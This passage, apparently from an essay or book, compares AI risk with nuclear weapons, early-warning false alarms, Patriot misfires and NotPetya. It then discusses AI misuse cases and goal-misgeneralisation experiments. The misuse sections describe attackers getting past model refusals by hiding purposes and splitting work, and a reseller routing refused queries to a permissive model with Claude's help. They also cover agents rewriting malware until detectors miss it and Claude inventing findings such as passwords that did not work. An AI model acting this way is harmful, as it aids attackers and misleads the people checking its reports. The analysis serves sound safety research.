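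A coded lock protects a weapon only if people install it and manage it properly. According to The President and the Bomb, Sandia's documentary covers the armed forces' resistance to some of these safety features. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, found that various tactical weapons still had no coded locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the code for launching Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977, and that crews had to confirm it as part of the launch checklist. The Air Force replied that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. That is consistent with Blair's claim, since nobody had launched one in war.

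### Goldsboro, 1961

In the early 1960s the United States kept B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, with nuclear weapons on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of them broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Each had a yield of about four megatons, the energy of four million tons of TNT. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, used a 1987 safety review and an internal Sandia film to reconstruct what one of the bombs did:

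1. A pin that the crew could pull from the cockpit kept the bomb's generator unarmed. The weapons bay twisted as the aircraft broke up, and this pulled the pin out.
2. The bomb fell from the bay, which pulled out a cable, and the generator began to supply power.
3. Switches that respond to air pressure operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch in it sent the signal to fire.
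5. The ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe", and this prevented a nuclear explosion.

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who later analysed the accident, counted four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The engineers in Sandia's film say that the ready-safe switch had operated unintentionally in about thirty other incidents.

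Counting safety devices can therefore give a false sense of security. Safety devices, like the two officers on a missile crew, multiply protection only if they fail independently. At Goldsboro, the same crash defeated two of them.

The bomb also worked mostly as designed. Its sensors were built to detect signs of a deliberate drop, such as the pull of the cable and rising air pressure, and a bomb falling out of a disintegrating aircraft produces nearly the same signs. Engineers later added better barriers, which *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) lists under the name Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. One component, the *strong link*, blocks the firing circuit until it receives a pattern of pulses that a fire or short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Another, the *weak link*, fails early in a fire, which disables the bomb before the strong link can fail.

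These are good solutions, and they rely on a fire not trying to guess the pattern. The institutions moved slowly. The Pentagon stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert only in 1968, after two more crashes, in Spain and Greenland (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

An accident with a warning system could be worse than one with a bomb, because it might lead people to start a war deliberately. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, wrongly showed a mass Soviet attack, with over 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not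 on board.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House memos, gave President Carter the official explanation of the alarm. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote that a test scenario had entered the live warning display by mistake. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles, and they dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. Brown concluded that the incident was reassuring overall, because people had been able to override the computer.

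*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that in NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, the test software's simulated attack moved into the warning display for reasons nobody could explain. It calls the popular story, in which a technician loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Accounts also differ about how far the alert went. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, while Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that nobody had ordered higher alert measures for any nuclear forces. Brown had better information, but he also had reason to play the incident down.

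Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, but this did not prevent the next false alarms. In June 1980 a NORAD computer that normally reported "000" missile launches began to replace some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Brown warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might cause a further alarm. An earlier false alarm had occurred on 3 October 1979, when a warning system reported a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The same people had to deal with all these faults, which had little else in common.

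The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made it resemble a rocket's exhaust to the satellite's sensors.

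Much of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. He could not have launched anything himself, and we don't know what his superiors would have done with a different report. But he did have a reason from outside the machine to doubt it, as the NORAD officers did when they checked the other sensors. In the same decade, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, which left less room for such doubts. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could set off a semi-automatic retaliatory strike.

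### Castle Bravo and two kinds of surprise

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6, within a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the usual explanation that the designers underestimated how much the bomb's solid fuel would contribute. About 40 per cent of the fuel's lithium was lithium-6, an isotope they expected to react with neutrons to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to do very little. But neutrons with enough energy also split lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium made more fusion possible, and the extra neutrons split more uranium. However, the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary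 of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that exactly why and how the scientists miscalculated remains classified.

The yield explains only part of the harm. Bravo exploded on an islet in a coral reef and threw up large amounts of radioactive debris, whereas the Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 produced much less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but those on Rongelap, 110 miles away, waited two days. Fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. The Navy had drawn that area to keep spies away, so being outside it did not mean being safe. One of the fishermen died that September, possibly in part because of the radiation.

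Bravo surprised its makers, so surprise alone does not distinguish AI from weapons, though people often say it does. A better distinction is whether one physical explanation removes the surprise. Once physicists know how lithium-7 reacts, they can include the reaction in their calculations for every later bomb that uses the fuel. Five weeks after Bravo, Koon, another bomb in the same series, produced about a tenth of the megaton its designers expected. They found that neutrons from its first stage had heated the second too early, a design fault they could correct.

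By contrast, developers who train a language model to stop giving a harmful answer to one question may find that it still gives the answer when somebody rewords the question. They have changed many of the model's numbers slightly without learning which of them produced the answer. This is a difference of degree, however, because some faults in AI systems have a single cause, such as a batch of mislabelled training examples, and NORAD's staff never fully explained the failure of November 1979 even though people had written the software by hand.

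It also matters whether a device adjusts its behaviour to bring about the same result when circumstances change. The Goldsboro bomb responded to its circumstances in a weak sense, since falling through denser air closed its pressure switches. But when the last switch blocked the firing signal, the bomb did nothing more and lay in the mud until a disposal team arrived. A system trying to explode would have looked for another way to complete the circuit.

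This affects how much a repair reduces the risk. Suppose a system has ten independent faults, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The total risk is about 9.6 per cent a year, and repairing nine faults reduces it to 1 per cent. But if the faults are routes to a forbidden result and an AI agent is looking for one, as the payment agent might, closing nine may hardly reduce the risk.

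### Are such accidents inevitable?

Repairs can create new faults as well as remove old ones. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The control panel light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Other readings made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each of these failures was fairly small, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

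Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely, in systems with two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to work out what is happening. A university is complex, but a problem in one department seldom spreads quickly to others. A dam is tightly coupled, but it is simple enough to understand. Perrow thought a nuclear power plant had both properties, and he argued that safety devices could make matters worse by adding more interactions. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

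Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, drew a more hopeful conclusion from organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, a power company and the Navy's aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. In their account, such *high-reliability organisations* put safety first, duplicate important checks, train constantly and let people near a problem act on it without waiting for a superior. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing.

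Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He searched their records for dangerous incidents and found many. The forces had looked like an easy case for the Berkeley group because they had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. A satellite had come over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated such a launch. NORAD therefore already had experience of tests that looked like attacks when the alarm of 1979 happened 17 years later.

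The 1968 bomber crash in Greenland is a particularly good illustration of Perrow's argument. The Air Force kept a B-52 near its warning radar at Thule so that, if the station's communications failed, the crew could report whether it still existed. The aircraft was meant to guard against false alarms, but it carried hydrogen bombs and crashed a few miles from the base. If one of the bombs had exploded, the United States would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, and the evidence would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

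Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the organisations had learned less than they should have, partly because officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual. He argued, as the National Security Archive notes, that the same false alarms could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Brown had viewed the 1979 alarm as a mistake that the system caught, but Sagan viewed it as evidence that more mistakes were likely.

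Both readings are reasonable, and the absence of a catastrophe does not settle which is right. If thirty incidents had each carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them safely would still be about one in five. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove because he gave no exact way to measure complexity or coupling. A defender can always say that a safe system was simpler than it looked, or that its operators have been lucky so far. Sagan's evidence shows that good intentions and duplicate safeguards are not enough, but it leaves open whether better organisation makes a difference.

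Perrow's theory applies even to machines without goals. If a firm connects a language model to its email, payments and servers, the resulting system can be complex and tightly coupled even if the model has no goals. One program might misread an invoice, a second might pay it and a third might close the supplier's account before any employee notices. Calling AI a tool is therefore not very reassuring. A firm could learn from NORAD that its staff need time to intervene and a source of information that does not depend on the system they are checking.

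### Weapons that select, spread or learn

The Patriot air-defence system shows what can happen when a weapon's operators have too little time and information. A Patriot battery tracks objects with radar, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the battery had received no reply to the signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to trust the system.

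Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. She did not order them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

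Harari is right that a bomb cannot decide whom to bomb, but by his loose standard for a decision, other weapons were already making such decisions two decades before he said this. The Patriot needed little agency to do so. It applied fixed rules to radar tracks, and if a rule classified aircraft as missiles, engineers could narrow it. The Patriot's crew was a weaker safeguard than the officers at NORAD because most of what the crew knew came from the computer that had made the mistake.

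NotPetya was a weapon that spread by itself. On 27 June 2017 attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, sent it out through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It scrambled the files on each infected computer and spread to other machines on the network by exploiting flaws in Windows and reusing passwords it collected from the computer's memory. Many international companies had an office in Ukraine that used the accounting program, and the code spread from there through their internal networks. It also hit companies in Russia. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild thousands of servers, and the White House later estimated the total damage at ten billion dollars.

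It isn't clear that all of this was an accident, since the attackers may not have minded damage outside Ukraine. But the code could not distinguish a Ukrainian tax office from a Danish shipping line, and it would have spread in the same way whatever its makers had wanted. NotPetya is a useful middle case because it had more than one route into a computer, so a machine without the Windows flaws could still be infected using a stolen password, but the list of routes was fixed. Researchers soon found that the code would not run on a computer that already held a file with a particular name, so creating that file protected the machine. No copy of NotPetya tried to delete the file or changed its behaviour to get around it.

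Viruses that infect people can get around such defences. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to spread again, first in China and the Soviet Union and then worldwide. It mostly affected people in their mid-twenties or younger, who had not been exposed to the earlier strains. Its genes were almost the same as those of viruses from around 1950. Influenza normally changes a great deal in 25 years, so most researchers think the strain had been stored in a freezer. It might have escaped from a laboratory or from a trial of a live-virus vaccine. Rozo and Gronvall argued in the journal *mBio* in 2015 that a vaccine trial was the likelier source. Nobody has proved either explanation, and there is no good evidence that the virus was a weapon.

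Influenza has no aims, but unlike a bomb, it can evolve around the measures used to control it. The virus makes errors when it copies itself, and copies that people's immune systems fail to recognise spread further than the rest. Over several years, this has much the same effect as a search for a way around the vaccine, so health authorities have to keep updating it. The fact that a system keeps getting past its safeguards therefore does not prove that it has a goal, because selection among many varying copies can produce the same result. But influenza gets around vaccines through blind trial and error across a huge number of infections, while a single AI agent might find a way past a safeguard by reading the safeguard's documentation.

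Of these cases, the Soviet army's anti-tank dogs are the most like a learned system. The army trained dogs to carry explosives to tanks from the 1930s and used them against German forces between 1941 and 1943. Trainers first tried to teach the dogs to release a time bomb and run back, but found this too difficult and switched to a bomb that exploded on contact with the tank and killed the dog. They hid food under tanks to teach the dogs to approach them.

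According to the usual story, the trainers used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. In battle, some dogs ignored the German tanks and ran under the Soviet ones, whose smell they knew. Others, frightened by the gunfire, jumped back into the Soviet trenches with their bombs. If the story is true, these were different failures. The frightened dogs had not learned to do the task under fire. The dogs that ran under Soviet tanks did the task well, but they had learned to find the tanks that came with food. During training, this led to the same behavior the army wanted. Researchers have since produced similar errors in AI systems under controlled conditions.

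The evidence for the story is thin. Popular histories repeat it, usually without citing a wartime report, and they differ about whether the dogs went by the smell of the fuel, the look of the tanks or simply what felt familiar. Soviet claims that dogs destroyed about 300 German tanks are also doubtful, since the army had reason to exaggerate. Dogs also want food and fear loud noises, so they are not an example of a device without motives. The story can illustrate how training might carry over wrongly, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. Once the army had captured a German tank, the trainers could have tested the dogs by parking it next to a Soviet one, with no food under either, and watching which tank the dogs approached.

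## Trials and case reports of people using AI to do harm

Misuse starts with a person who wants to do harm, unlike the accident at Goldsboro, where nobody wanted the bombs to fall. The comparison between AI and weapons should be strongest for misuse, because that person supplies the aim, so it matters much less whether the technology has a goal of its own.

Whether the person succeeds depends on their intent, their access to the means, their skill and the defences against them. As a rough model, these factors multiply. Suppose that 1,000 people want to make a certain weapon, one in ten of them can get the materials, one in a hundred of those has the skill, and defences stop nine in ten of the remaining attempts. The expected number of attacks is 0.1. If a new technology makes the skill ten times as common, the expected number rises to 1, even with no change in intent.

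Weapons have long changed who can do harm and how much skill it takes. Armies adopted muskets partly because recruits could learn to use them much faster than longbows. AI fits the same model if it mainly gives people knowledge and abilities they lacked.

Guru, Moix and Klein investigate misuse at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), they imagine an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a program that can spread from computer to computer. This case is awkward for the weapons model, because it is hard to imagine somebody making a working rifle by accident. The user has no harmful intent, so a formula that multiplies intent by the other factors gives a risk of zero, even though the program is dangerous. For this reason, the investigators add the factors when they rate suspicious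 accounts.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the shortage of skill

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, came to believe that his followers should hasten the apocalypse, and they released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of the American think tank CNAS. The cult also tried for years to make biological weapons. Members sprayed the results from trucks near American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, but apparently harmed nobody.

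In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) drew on interviews and letters from the cult's former leaders to find out why it had trouble making weapons from bacteria, even with millions of dollars to spend. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the project, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had trained on viruses and wasn't good at working with bacteria. Researchers use the term *tacit knowledge* for this kind of skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

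In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, argues that the cult's programme had so many weaknesses that fixing one would not have saved it. He finds the case both comforting and worrying, because much of the failure came from bungling that a later group might avoid. The cult also shelved its programmes several times because it feared a raid, even though the police were remarkably lax. Asahara struggled to learn how the work was going, since his lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him.

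### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A language model could help such a group by explaining why an experiment failed, though it can't do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory and five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without *safety classifiers*, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

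Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that this is weak evidence about whether the models helped. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

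In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The people with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among them, 69 per cent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they finished about six days sooner.

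The researchers estimate a ratio of only 1.3 for the whole sequence of three core tasks, again with a wide range. Multiplying the three tasks' ratios of 1.4 together would give about 2.7, but that assumes success at one task is unrelated to success at the next, whereas a careful participant will probably do well at several.

A null result in 2025 would apply to later models only if the obstacle was one that better models can't remove, such as a novice's lack of manual skill. There is some evidence for that, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often quickly give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t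 LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found a great deal of incorrect advice, including the wrong pieces of DNA for a task. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with a current one. However, accurate advice may still not be enough, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

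Models already help novices a lot on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices were part of what limited the results, and that a system that does more of the work itself would depend less on the user's ability to ask good questions. But most of Aum's problems were in the laboratory, where somebody still has to do the work by hand.

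Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people worried about biological weapons rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They and their co-authors, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this view, because more than half of the people without models taught themselves to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the core sequence, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

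### People who already have the skill

A trial with novices can't show how much a model helps an expert. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests of its 2025 models clearly showed they could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. For its current models, the company says the evidence is no longer certain enough to give the same assurance. This is weaker than saying the models do help, but it was enough for the company to put stronger restrictions on them.

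The same report describes five cases of working scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu got mostly clerical help, because the classifiers left only the company's weaker models available for that work. Another user had Opus 5, a much stronger model, spend about an hour drafting an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the stated purpose was to weaken a virus. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Such cases are a practical difficulty for the misuse model, because intent distinguishes a weapons programme from a vaccine programme and the developer usually can't observe it.

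Intent was clearer in the case of a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human software engineers. One copy of the model wrote guidance software, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. It already had the hardware and some expertise, so the model mainly saved it from hiring more engineers.

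### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Computer attacks need no laboratory, so a model can do more of the work itself. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

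The human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Between these decisions, Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested the passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

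According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the volume and pattern of requests, which reached several per second, and from Claude reading far more than it wrote. This is good evidence that nobody was typing each command, but weaker evidence of how much Claude decided. An ordinary script can also send requests quickly, and the attackers had built software that divided the campaign into tasks and moved it from one stage to the next. It also isn't clear what the percentage measures, since in the example above humans account for only 3 or 4 per cent of the working time rather than the remaining 10 to 20.

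Almost everything known about the campaign comes from the company whose product the attackers used. AI CERTs, a certification company, mentions unnamed researchers who urged caution because independent validation was limited. Several security researchers complained at the time that the report included no server addresses or code samples that other investigators could check against their own records. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the story as an attempt to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. But a commercial motive doesn't make the account false, and parts of it are unflattering to the product. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

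Guru and colleagues later compared GTG-1002 with 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 had the highest possible risk score but used only 30 different attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed in how its operators had connected the techniques so that the model could carry out one after another. Across all the accounts, technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. Anthropic caught these accounts and scored them by its own method, so they may not be typical of attackers, but the results fit the idea that the model now supplies much of the skill. By September 2026 the company was reporting the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone.

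### Weapon or accomplice?

GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they gave it tasks that looked harmless one at a time. The comparison with a weapon doesn't fit well here, because nobody needs a cover story to fire a rifle. "Accomplice" doesn't fit either, because an accomplice knows about a crime and agrees to help, and the operators hid the purpose of the work. The criminal law term *innocent agent* fits better. It refers to somebody whom an offender tricks into carrying out a crime, such as a courier who doesn't know that a parcel contains poison. The law treats the offender as the person who committed the crime, so Margaryan's concern that talk of machine agency lets people escape responsibility doesn't rule out this description.

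The weapon model still fits how the victims were chosen, but it is a worse guide to how an attack will respond to defences. NotPetya never adapted to defences, but the September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software. If any could, the agents rewrote the software and tried again until none did. The aim came entirely from the group, but the agents searched for a way past the defences. Defenders can therefore face a system that keeps searching like this even when it would have no goal without a human.

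### Refusing requests and copying models

An AI model can refuse a request because of what the person seems to be planning, which no ordinary weapon can do. A gun fires for anybody who pulls the trigger, and a coded lock opens for anybody who has the code. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers in case the training fails.

Refusals do hinder attackers. They blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests and kept the bird flu researcher away from the strongest models. But the Yemeni group got other requests through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. One company reselling AI access to virologists built a system that sent questions to a more permissive competitor's model whenever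 Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for it, because the developers described the project as a way to reduce excessive refusals. A refusal by one developer's model may therefore set an attacker back only by the difference in capability between that model and the best one that will answer.

Refusal also stops legitimate work, since somebody designing a vaccine can ask the same question. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. This is much closer to how governments handle explosives, where the seller checks the buyer's licence and doesn't judge each blast. Unlike a weapon, a model can refuse, but in the most dangerous field its developer relies on an old method of weapons control.

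A more important difference is that AI models can be copied. A thief who steals a rifle has one rifle, and the owner knows it is gone. If a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, anyone can easily copy the file and the developer can't recall it. Anyone with the file can also train the model further to remove its refusals. Governments can restrict enriched uranium, and to some extent the chips that large models run on, because these are scarce physical things. Banning an account doesn't affect a model that runs on the user's own computers. Anthropic found that a Chinese military researcher was running such a model alongside Claude while he built software for choosing air-defence targets.

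People can copy an AI model, unlike a bomb or a rifle, but they can also copy malicious software and share plans for a gun. A copied model can help each new user fix mistakes, which plans don't do. The cost of running the largest models still limits how many people can use them this way.

### Where to put the defences

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training models to refuse can't be the main defence against misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. Their example is an attacker who uses a model to write a persuasive email to a company's employee. The same email could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and the information that distinguishes them is in the attacker's other software. Giving the model much more information about its users would help it judge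 requests, but would also create new opportunities to steal that information. They would therefore put the main defences downstream, where attackers try to use the model's output. For email, these defences include spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they include checks on people who order materials.

GTG-1002 is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the model, since Claude carried out tasks whose purpose it couldn't detect. The case also shows a defence that their email example leaves out. Each task seemed innocent on its own, but Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long and the company could look across many conversations. A developer can therefore detect some misuse that its model misses, if the model runs on the developer's computers. If an attacker runs a copied model, only the downstream defences remain,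 so Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen them is hard to dispute.

The main objection is that some harms leave little time for downstream defences to work. One criminal group used a single stolen password-like token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian group's agents could, at least in theory, rewrite its software faster than security firms could learn to recognise it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before anybody attacks. This works well for an organisation that installs repairs quickly, but a hospital with old equipment may take months to install them.

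The time available to defend against a biological weapon depends on the stage at which the defence acts. Once a disease is spreading, making and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Suppliers can check orders before a weapon exists, and this would work the same way whether the buyer got his instructions from a model or a textbook. Aum bought the equipment and materials for its sarin on the open market. But the check fails if one supplier doesn't carry it out, and then any delay that AI developers can cause at an earlier stage matters more. At present that delay can be short. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service for virologists, and the operator was back within days.

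## Experiments on what AI systems learn beyond their training

In the misuse cases, a person supplied the harmful aim, even when they hid it from the model. Researchers have also trained systems on one task and found that they learned harmful behaviour nobody had asked for. Because a bomb doesn't learn, these experiments bear directly on the comparison with weapons.

### How a perfect score can mislead

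Suppose developers want a system to follow a rule R and reward it accordingly, but a different rule R′ would give the same rewards in every training situation. Training uses only these rewards, so it *underdetermines* what the system learns. The system could end up pursuing either R or R′, and more training of the same kind wouldn't favor R. The developers will find out which rule it pursues only when it meets a situation in which the two rules disagree.

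Ordinary devices can also pass a test for the wrong reason. A thermostat with its switch stuck in the "on" position will pass if somebody tests it only on freezing days. But an engineer can open the thermostat and find the stuck switch, while the developers of a learned system have no drawings that show them where to look for a fault.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going to the right-hand end earned the same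 reward as going for the coin.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system in a new situation competently pursues an aim that only coincided with the intended one in training. An agent that had forgotten how to jump would also have scored badly, but it couldn't have used its skills to do anything unwanted.

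In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels. The baseline agent got it almost as often, in 55.50 per cent, because a character crossing the level often hits the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent seems to have learned to move right rather than to "go to the end." When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned something different. It gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these values. So one training run with a correct reward produced two different wrong aims in the same system.

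When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the test. Judging by the later rerun, an agent that always runs to the end misses about two in five of the moved coins, so it would have lost less than 1 per cent of its reward in training. That small loss was enough to favour going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported another replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in it.

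Variation didn't always help so quickly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. They also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in the training data made this a mistake, since only the developers could say whether they had wanted yellow things or lines.

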